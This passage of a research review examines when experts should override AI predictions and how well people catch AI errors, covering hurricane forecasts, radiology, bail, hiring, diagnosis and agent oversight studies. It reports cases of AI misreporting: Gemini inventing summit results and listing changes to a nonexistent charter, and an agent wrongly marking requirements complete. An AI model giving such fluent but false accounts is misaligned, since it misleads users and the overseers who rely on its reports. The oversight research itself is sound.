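In the Atlantic, the official track forecasts missed by an average of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days. Except for DeepMind's, they beat every model in the comparison, including the combinations that are usually hardest to beat. In the eastern Pacific, they set accuracy records. DeepMind's forecasts, which averaged many runs, were more accurate than the official ones at the ranges in the table. The Atlantic comparison leaves out the season's first two storms, for which DeepMind's forecasts were not available.

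DeepMind has kept its lead in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), from a Florida television station, presents figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre. Up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind had smaller track errors than the official forecast and every other publicly available model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The centre will probably publish its report on 2026 in spring 2027, since its report on 2025 is dated 30 March 2026.

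So on tracks, forecasters would have done better on average at most ranges by replacing their own forecast with DeepMind's. They may still have had useful information of their own but given DeepMind's model too little weight, which is understandable in its first season. They also have a reason not to follow any model's latest run too closely, because people who plan evacuations need stable forecasts, and official forecasts change less from one cycle to the next than the models' forecasts do.

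Average errors also can't show whether combining human forecasts with DeepMind's would beat DeepMind alone. If two forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces the mean squared error by 10%. Official Atlantic forecasts for 2025 tended to place storms too far northeast or east-northeast, and this bias grew at longer ranges. A combined forecast could correct for the bias, but only if it persists from one season to the next. The evidence that people can improve DeepMind's track forecasts is therefore weak. It is strongest for the Atlantic four or five days ahead, where DeepMind had no clear lead over human forecasters.

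### Intensity and sudden strengthening

Forecasters have more to contribute on intensity. Many storms in the 2025 Atlantic season strengthened rapidly, and Cangialosi and colleagues found that official forecasts predicted this strengthening better than the guidance did. NOAA, the centre's parent agency, gives the example of Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025. Five days before landfall, the official forecast predicted that Melissa would strengthen rapidly into a Category 4 hurricane. But DeepMind predicted Melissa's track as well as the forecasters did, or slightly better.

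AI models differ much more on intensity than on tracks. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European weather centre's AI model also beat the official track forecasts in 2025, across the Atlantic and Pacific combined, but showed essentially no skill at predicting intensity. A forecaster could improve on that model's wind speeds by using another source.

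Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) describes a preliminary analysis by Franklin in which DeepMind was the best model for both track and intensity in both oceans. The official forecasts may therefore have a smaller advantage over DeepMind than over guidance in general. The 2025 record still supports keeping a forecaster's judgement most strongly for rapid strengthening, because people who had seen the models' forecasts of it improved on them.

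## Field studies of experts who override AI predictions

Like hurricane forecasters, doctors, judges and recruiters often see a model's prediction and can then overrule it. Their employers hope that they will correct the model's mistakes. Most of the evidence suggests that following the AI would have been more accurate on average, although some experts and some kinds of case are exceptions.

### A hundred experiments on people with AI advice

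Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The differences below are in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

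| People with AI, compared with | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

So the AI usually helped the people, but when the AI was the stronger of the two, the people made its results worse.

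Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues. The AI was right 73% of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so their overrides lost a net four correct answers per 100 reviews. People identifying birds in photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, 17 points better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

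Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies and offered a reason. The typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session and never found out which answers were right. In experiments that gave explanations without this feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.31). In experiments that gave both, they tended to do better (+0.30), though the true difference could be zero. None of the studies varied the feedback, so something else about the experiments could explain the contrast. Feedback at work is often incomplete too. A recruiter, for example, never learns how rejected applicants would have done.

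### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied why professionals gain so little from a good prediction. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past cases. The radiologists sometimes saw an AI's probabilities, and sometimes the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, used only the X-ray. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists who saw both the X-ray and the history.

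The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

The average hides two opposite effects. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a patient did not have a condition, and did harm when it was uncertain. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combine the two opinions. Let $p_0$ be the radiologist's own probability that the condition is present, $s$ the AI's prediction and $p$ the radiologist's final probability. Then

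$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\ln\frac{P(s \mid \text{present})}{P(s \mid \text{absent})} + d\,\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

A perfect reasoner would have $b = d = 1$ and would count only what the AI's prediction adds to their own knowledge. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight ($b = 0.26$, compared with $d = 0.88$). They also treated it as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same image they had examined.

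Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow, decides it means nothing, and puts the chance at 10%. The AI's estimate is 30% because of the same shadow. The radiologist should stay at 10%, having already considered the shadow. But 30% is well above the usual rate, so the radiologist treats it as new evidence of illness, and with the estimated weights their probability rises to 17%.

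The radiologists' judgments contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. Among patients with similar AI predictions, radiologists working without the AI gave higher probabilities to those who had the condition than to those who did not. A formula that weighted both opinions reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. So the AI was not efficient relative to these radiologists, even though most of them would have been more accurate if they had copied it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists get better at combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone.

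These results use expert opinion as the standard of accuracy, which may favour radiologists over an AI if the experts share the radiologists' habits. The results were similar under several other definitions of the right answer, but they concern one older algorithm.

### Written cases and real patients

Language models can do more of a doctor's work than an image classifier can, and in several trials they have done better alone than doctors who used them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

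A better procedure may narrow this gap. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 clinicians worked with a version of GPT that compared its own diagnosis with theirs and commented on the disagreements. Accuracy was 75% with the usual reference tools, 82% when the clinician gave an opinion first, and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly better than the clinicians who used it, but there was no sign that they improved on it.

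Other trials test only whether the AI improves the doctor.

- In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians included the right diagnosis in their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it.
- In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a radiology experiment, two formats of advice raised accuracy by 5.0 and 2.5 percentage points. Either gain could be due to chance.

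*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) calls the evidence from realistic settings "limited and mixed".

Doctors can improve on an AI's diagnoses when someone else combines their opinions with the AI's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different errors. Adding even one person to a group of AI models helped, since the doctors' opinions contained information that the AI's answers lacked.

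Written cases probably understate what doctors can add. Before a case is written, someone has examined the patient and chosen which findings to include, so the doctor and the AI have the same information. A doctor seeing a real patient may notice that the patient is short of breath or seems confused about their medicines. The emergency doctors who knew something a nine-item risk score left out were treating real patients. A language model's lead on written cases is good evidence that it reasons well from a complete summary, but a hospital also needs someone to produce that summary.

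### Judges who override a risk score

Angelova and colleagues studied real bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Judges there decide whether to release defendants before trial, and the law allows them to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. An algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and past convictions, then recommends release or detention. The judges can override it for any reason. The study covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

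Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, using estimates for defendants whose outcomes nobody observed. The judges' choices raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random.

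Releasing every defendant would have lowered the estimated misconduct rate among those released, from 15.9% to 14.7%. However, more defendants would have missed court or been arrested again, about 15 per 100 instead of 13, because more people would have been free.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This estimate has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or about 20%. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half. This is good evidence that some judges are more skilled than others, but not that the best ones beat the algorithm.

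The more skilled judges overrode the algorithm no less often than the less skilled judges, and in similar cases. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Former police officers were less likely to be in the more skilled group, but years of experience made no detectable difference.

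These comparisons define skill generously. The more skilled group includes every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so many judges in that group may also have done worse than the algorithm.

Judges may also follow or override a recommendation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. The rate returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Her results are consistent with judges finding a release easier to defend if the algorithm supported it.

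### Managers who hire against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. Half of all workers left within about three months, so the firms cared a great deal about how long people stayed. Introducing the test lengthened job tenure by about a quarter.

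The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a higher-rated applicant went unhired. They compared 445 managers, adjusting for location and applicant mix. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time.

Hoffman and colleagues tested whether these managers simply had weak green applicants to choose from. They looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Compared with the red applicants chosen ahead of them, green applicants stayed about 14% longer and yellow applicants about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, which could be chance. The managers also do not seem to have accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster workers, since those who made more exceptions did not hire people who produced noticeably more per hour.

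The data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned the job down. The result remained in groups with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy. But comparing managers who make many exceptions with those who make few does not show that every exception is a mistake, since a manager who makes only a few may choose them well. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's judgement may be more valuable in skilled jobs or teamwork.

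### When an override helps

On yes/no decisions, an AI's error rate limits how often an expert can usefully override it. Suppose an AI is wrong in a share $e$ of cases and an expert reverses a larger share, $r$. Even an expert who catches every error also spoils $r - e$ correct answers, so the gain in accuracy is at most

$$e - (r - e) = 2e - r.$$

An expert who reverses more than twice as many answers as the AI gets wrong will always lower accuracy. The limit is 20% of cases if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 4% if it is wrong 2% of the time. More overrides can still be worthwhile when one kind of error does much more harm than the other, as when a doctor orders a cheap test to rule out cancer.

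The best-supported reason for experts to override an AI prediction is that they have information the AI lacks. Clinical histories made the radiologists more accurate, and the more skilled judges seem to have benefited from facts not included in the risk score. But experts benefit only if they weigh this information well. All the judges received the same kind of report on each defendant, and most still did worse than the algorithm.

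This advantage may also shrink as AI systems read more of the information experts use. The bail judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing began. The report's notes on mental illness or homelessness did not affect the risk score, but a language model could read them. The language models of 2026 are also much more complex than a points score, a hiring questionnaire or an image classifier, so experts may have less to add. But a language model can misread a note, an error that a points score cannot make.

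An expert may also recognize an unusual case. An algorithm that learns from past cases can be badly wrong about a patient with a rare combination of illnesses, while a doctor can work out how one illness affects the other. The input may also be faulty, such as when someone attaches another patient's blood test to the file. A doctor who notices this knows that the AI's prediction is based on the wrong patient's data, even if the AI is generally better at making predictions.

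Experiments tend to leave out some of the cases where experts might have most reason to distrust the AI. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, excluded children's X-rays and poor-quality images. Their results may therefore understate the value of overrides in a hospital, where radiologists have to read those images too.

### A loss on average can hide useful overrides

Suppose an expert reverses 100 of an AI's yes/no answers, 20 because a record contradicts the data the AI used and 80 on a hunch.

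| Reason | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record contradicts the AI's data | 15 | 5 | +10 |
| A hunch | 30 | 50 | −20 |
| All overrides | 45 | 55 | −10 |

Taken together, this expert's overrides make the AI's predictions worse, but the first kind alone would improve them. The expert knows the reason for each override when making it, so the AI is not efficient relative to them.

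Averages can also hide differences between experts. If one judge in ten improves on a risk score and the others make its predictions worse, the average judge should follow the score, but the score is still not efficient relative to the best judges. The evidence against efficiency is strongest for the X-ray algorithm and for language models on written cases, because adding human opinions improved on the AI alone. For bail, the evidence rests on an uncertain minority of judges, and the hiring study cannot settle the question.

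### Verdicts by domain

| Domain | Do experts' overrides improve accuracy? | Date | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed experimental tasks | Yes where people are better than the AI, no where the AI is better | Studies from 2020 to 2023 | Strong for the averages, weak for the reasons |
| Chest X-rays | Not for most radiologists, though a formula can use their opinions to improve on the AI | 2026 paper, 2019 algorithm | Strong for this algorithm |
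| Diagnosis from written cases | Probably not when one doctor decides, but pooled opinions help | Trials from 2024 and 2025 | Moderate |
| Diagnosis of real patients with a language model | Unclear | 2026 | Weak, because written cases leave out what doctors learn from patients |
| Bail | No for about 90% of judges, possibly yes for the rest | Cases from 2016 to 2020 | Strong for the average, weak for the minority |
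| Hiring for low-skilled service work | Probably not | 2015 | Moderate, because the study did not observe job offers |
| Hurricanes | Yes for rapid strengthening, probably not for most track forecasts | 2025 season | Moderate, from one season |

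## Experiments on whether people notice errors in AI output

People can often check a language model's finished answer by redoing a sum, opening a source or running code, whereas a judge who overrides a risk score can't look up whether the defendant will miss court. Even an error that few people could have foreseen, such as "mummy" for "myyum", can be easy to recognise. If people reliably recognised errors, it would matter much less that they are poor at foreseeing them, because they could read every answer and discard the bad ones.

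Zhou and colleagues found that people can spot wrong AI answers to anagrams and easy sums but often accept wrong answers to other questions. Later experiments give a better idea of how much people miss and why.

### What readers learn from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these judgements with the model's internal confidence, which participants could not see. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

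| AUC | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' confidence | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Suppose readers reject 20% of the right answers. If their ratings follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.59 means they reject about 30% of the wrong ones. With an AUC of 0.75, they would reject about 54%.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. That selection cannot explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

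In a second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Explanations also made Hong and Roth's volunteers, who predicted a model's next answer, more confident but not much more accurate.

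Readers trusted "I am not sure" much less than "I am sure", so Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the judgements in which the two agreed. In those judgements, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. The result still needs a direct test with new readers, but it suggests that the models' internal confidence contained useful information about their errors that their usual explanations left out.

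Participants judged the model better when its wording matched its confidence, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. They rarely knew the subject. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right on 39% of the same questions.

### Long answers with many sources

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what readers overlook. Three academics evaluated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat to 23 prompts, and two analysts then studied the answers and the evaluations.

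Some prompts asked about things that do not exist. Gemini described the results of an "AI & Democracy Summit" that never took place and cited credible sources about related topics. When asked about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education, it correctly replied that there was no such charter but then listed changes. None of the evaluators reported this.

The evaluators tended to rate answers higher for being longer and having more references, even when the references were weak or irrelevant. They also confused criteria they were supposed to apply separately, such as correctness and depth. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that fluent, well-structured writing makes errors harder to notice.

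The study is better at showing how this happens than how often. All the participants came from one institution, and the analysis depends on how two people interpreted written comments. A copying mistake also prevented the team from assessing citations in the first of three rounds. Most importantly, the researchers did not vary fluency or citations while keeping the content the same, so they could not isolate the effect of either. The evidence on length is stronger because Steyvers and colleagues did vary it.

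### Questioning the model and researching its answers

Readers might do better if they could question the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people and two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and could then change their answers. When the researchers had asked GPT-3.5 directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants also read its arguments for both answers before the conversation.

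| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| People will be more accurate after talking with the model | Yes, accuracy rose from 55% to 71% |
| They will then be more accurate than the model alone | No, the model scored 75% |
| They will move less towards the model's answer when it is wrong | Yes |
| Reading arguments for both answers will improve accuracy | No detectable overall benefit |

People who talked with the model therefore did worse than if they had accepted its original answers. The model had got 192 questions wrong, one for each participant, and people answered 72 of these correctly (38%). Random guessing would have got about 96 right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. The overall score implies that people also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had originally got right, more than the 72 they corrected.

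Reading both arguments helped on the questions the model got wrong. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the benefit was too small to detectably raise overall accuracy.

In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 similar questions. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched each question online, for a suggested 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so neither group scored higher than it would have by accepting every answer. A separate group of ten people who researched without any AI help also got 73%.

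Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain true claims, and each one a person confirms makes the conclusion look more credible. But an unbiased person who knew little about the subject could make the same mistake, so the study is stronger evidence that people became overconfident than that confirmation bias was the cause.

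### Checking an agent's work

AI agents produce longer and more complicated work than a single answer, so checking it takes more effort. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. On two tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

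Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had usually done some checking.

| How far participants got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Had code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did more than run the supplied checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
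| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without a task-specific test. In one task, the agent's code for a running total of charges ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants who tested a specific risk fixed 65% of the defects, compared with 6% for the others. Those who understood the task best may have been more likely both to choose a good test and to repair the code. Even so, recognising an error in complicated work seems to require some foresight, because a reviewer has to guess what might be wrong before choosing a test.

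The evidence on whether people notice security flaws in AI-written code is mixed. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it more secure. In another experiment, Sandoval and colleagues found only marginal differences.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that answers questions by searching the web and leaves a long record of its steps. In the first study, the agent had to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. It guessed the youth price for six users, and only three of them noticed.

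The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve people judged answers with both the old and new interfaces. Accuracy was 73% with the old one and 77% with the new one, but the detailed figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. People found errors faster with the new interface (in 230 seconds instead of 271), but they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6). Green check marks beside requirements that the agent had wrongly reported as complete may have contributed to this confidence.

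### Expertise and time

Actual knowledge of the task seems to help. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these figures are rough. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not detectably better at judging GPT-3.5's answers.

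Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the programming study and 51% in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. More of their checks were relevant in the second half, and they interpreted these checks better, but they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

There is less evidence on time pressure. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said they checked less when they were in a hurry, but the experiment did not vary the time available. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though the repair took some of the extra time. More time does not guarantee better checking either, as the freelancers' 20 minutes of research showed.

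### When errors are rare

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this among people who label data. In one study, labelers missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items contained a target. Combining more people's judgements usually reduces mistakes, but it did not reduce these misses because most people made the same mistake.

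Fading attention is one possible reason. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch, and that operators check an automated system less when it seldom fails. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that a single success can make people relax.

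Even a reviewer whose attention never fades would miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose this reviewer can tell right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.92, and rejects an answer only when it is more likely wrong than right. With bell-shaped ratings, the results are as follows.

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Share the reviewer catches | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|---|
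| 500 | 84% | 79 |
| 100 | 46% | 54 |
| 20 | 17% | 17 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. But when errors are rare, most answers that look suspicious are right, so the reviewer needs stronger evidence before rejecting one. Fewer errors get through in total, but the reviewer removes only 3 of the 20 errors in the last row. A stricter reviewer could catch 84% of those 20, but would also reject about 155 right answers. That would be sensible if a missed error did at least 49 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

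### Why better models may be harder to check

Errors become rarer as models improve, but the ones that remain may be harder to spot. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. They catch 55% overall. If the next version makes only 10 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, they catch 34%. The number of errors they miss still falls from 45 to 33, so users are better off even though reviewers catch a smaller share.

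Developers have a reason to remove obvious errors first, because users complain about them. Some ways of finding errors may also stop working. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, many of the people who corrected GPT-3.5 did so after getting it to contradict itself, which would happen less often with a more consistent model. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, part of the advantage may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they did not. This strategy helps less as models correctly answer more of the questions that people can.

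*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that oversight has become harder as AI systems have become more capable, and that reviewing their output cannot reliably catch errors. This is too pessimistic for work that people or computers can check easily. Anyone can see that a model has misread a clock by three hours, and a computer can check a Lean proof of any length.

The effect of rarity on how well people spot targets is well established, but mostly in monitoring tasks other than reading a chatbot's answers. The claim that the remaining errors are more plausible has less support, because none of these experiments gave the same reviewers errors from both an older and a newer model. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. In the programming study, for instance, four of every six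 pieces of code contained a planted defect. The share of silent defects that participants fixed also varied widely across tasks, from 8% to 75%.

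## Spot-checking and delegation when failures are hard to foresee

Readers miss some of the errors in what they read, and they rarely have time to read everything. AI can now produce work faster than people can verify it, as Murray writes for MIT's business school, so anyone who delegates work to an AI system has to choose which outputs to check.

### What foresight is worth

Suppose an AI system processes 10,000 insurance claims and gets 200 wrong, all of them among the 400 claims from abroad. A reviewer who checks 400 claims at random will find about 8 of the errors, while a reviewer who knows to check the foreign claims will find all 200.

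If 2% of a system's claims are wrong, a random check of 100 claims will find no errors about 13% of the time. Even if 300 random checks find no errors, the error rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate would pass about one time in 20. As a rule of thumb, when a check finds no errors, the highest plausible error rate is 3 divided by the number of claims checked, so lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks.

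These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. Programmers working with a coding agent fixed only 39% of silent defects. If reviewers caught errors at that rate, 300 checks that found no errors would rule out only error rates above about 2.5%.

The gap between 8 errors and 200 also overstates the value of foresight when the reviewer can follow up. All 8 errors in the random check would be in foreign claims, which make up only 4% of the total. A reviewer who noticed this could check the other 384 foreign claims and find the remaining 192 errors. They would then have found the same errors as a reviewer with foresight, using about 400 more checks.

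### Dividing up the checks

When failures cluster, it makes sense to start with a few checks in every category. If the claims fall into 25 categories of 400, checking ten in each takes 250 checks. Half of the claims in the foreign category are wrong, so the chance of finding no errors in the ten checked there is about one in 1,000. Checking the other 390 foreign claims brings the total to 640.

This works only if the errors are concentrated in some of the categories. If the reviewer had grouped the claims by date, 250 checks would have found about five errors scattered across the groups. So the reviewer needs some idea of which differences between claims might affect the error rate, but doesn't need to know in advance which category is bad.

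The cost of an error matters as much as its probability. Let $p$ be the chance that an output is wrong, $d$ the chance that a reviewer catches the error, $L$ the loss it would cause and $c$ the cost of a check. Ignoring false alarms, a check is worthwhile when

$$p\,d\,L > c.$$

| | Customer emails | Large payments |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 5% | 0.1% |
| Loss from an error | €10 | €100,000 |
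| Chance that a reviewer catches it | 80% | 80% |
| Expected saving per check | €0.40 | €80 |

If a check costs €5, reviewers should check every payment and only enough emails to monitor the error rate, even though an email is 50 times as likely to be wrong. Checking every payment saves money as long as more than one in 16,000 is wrong, so nobody has to predict which ones will go wrong. Spot checks can't replace checking every payment, because the error rate could still be 1% after 300 clean checks, which would mean an expected loss of €1,000 per payment.

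### Starting again after an update

A record of past errors may not apply to the next version of a model, as happened with Claude Opus 4.7 on the car wash question. Morris and colleagues propose tracking how much the jaggedness index changes between model generations. A large change would be a reason to test again, but a stable index doesn't guarantee that the weak spots are the same, because the index would not change if a model's best and worst tasks swapped places.

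Suppose an update halves the number of wrong claims to 100, all of them now for domestic water damage. A reviewer who keeps checking only foreign claims will find no errors and may conclude that the new version is perfect. A random check of 300 claims from all categories would find at least one error about 95% of the time. After an update, most checks should therefore cover all categories again.

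Reviewers can save some work by running the new version on claims they have already checked. They already know whether an unchanged answer is right, so they only have to check the answers that changed. This is less useful for letters or reports, where the wording changes on every run.

### Why a benchmark score misstates value

Before using an AI system, an organisation often has only public benchmark scores to judge it by. The economist Joshua Gans models how these scores can mislead in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, which compares an AI system to a bridge that is weakest in the middle of its long spans. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average length of the span they are on, weighted by distance walked, is 6.8 metres.

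In the mathematical version, the system has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. If the points lie at random with density $\lambda$, the average gap between them is $1/\lambda$. A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap, so the average gap around a task is $2/\lambda$, and the expected squared error is twice what it would be if all gaps were the average length. More training adds points and shrinks every gap, but the long gaps remain just as long relative to the short ones.

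This explains why a benchmark is misleading only if the benchmark contains too many tasks close to what the system knows. A benchmark with the same mix of tasks that users bring would not have this bias.

The model also gives a value for knowing where a system is reliable. A user who can't tell good answers from bad ones should adopt the system only if it is worth using on average. A user who knows the expected error on each task gains something even from a system that isn't worth using on average, by using it only where it is reliable. If using the system for every task has zero value, this knowledge is worth about a third as much as a perfect answer on every task, according to Gans's formula.

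Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a revised version of the paper, puts the emphasis on each organisation's own mix of tasks. A system does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when an organisation uses it most for the tasks it handles worst. In a simple version, let $e_k$ be the error rate in category $k$, $w_k$ that category's share of the organisation's work and $b_k$ its share of the benchmark. Then

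$$\text{error rate in use} - \text{error rate on the benchmark} = \sum_k (w_k - b_k)\,e_k.$$

| | Error rate | Share of benchmark | Share of firm A's work | Share of firm B's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering letters | 2% | 1/3 | 15% | 47.5% |
| Summarising reports | 2% | 1/3 | 15% | 47.5% |
| Reading tables | 14% | 1/3 | 70% | 5% |
| Overall error rate | | 6% | 10.4% | 2.6% |

The benchmark score overstates performance for firm A and understates it for firm B. Gans recommends that providers publish results by category, so that each organisation can weight them by its own mix of work.

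### When to audit the mix of tasks

This kind of audit can take little work, because counting how many past tasks involved tables doesn't require checking any answers. It is worth doing only if the result could change a decision.

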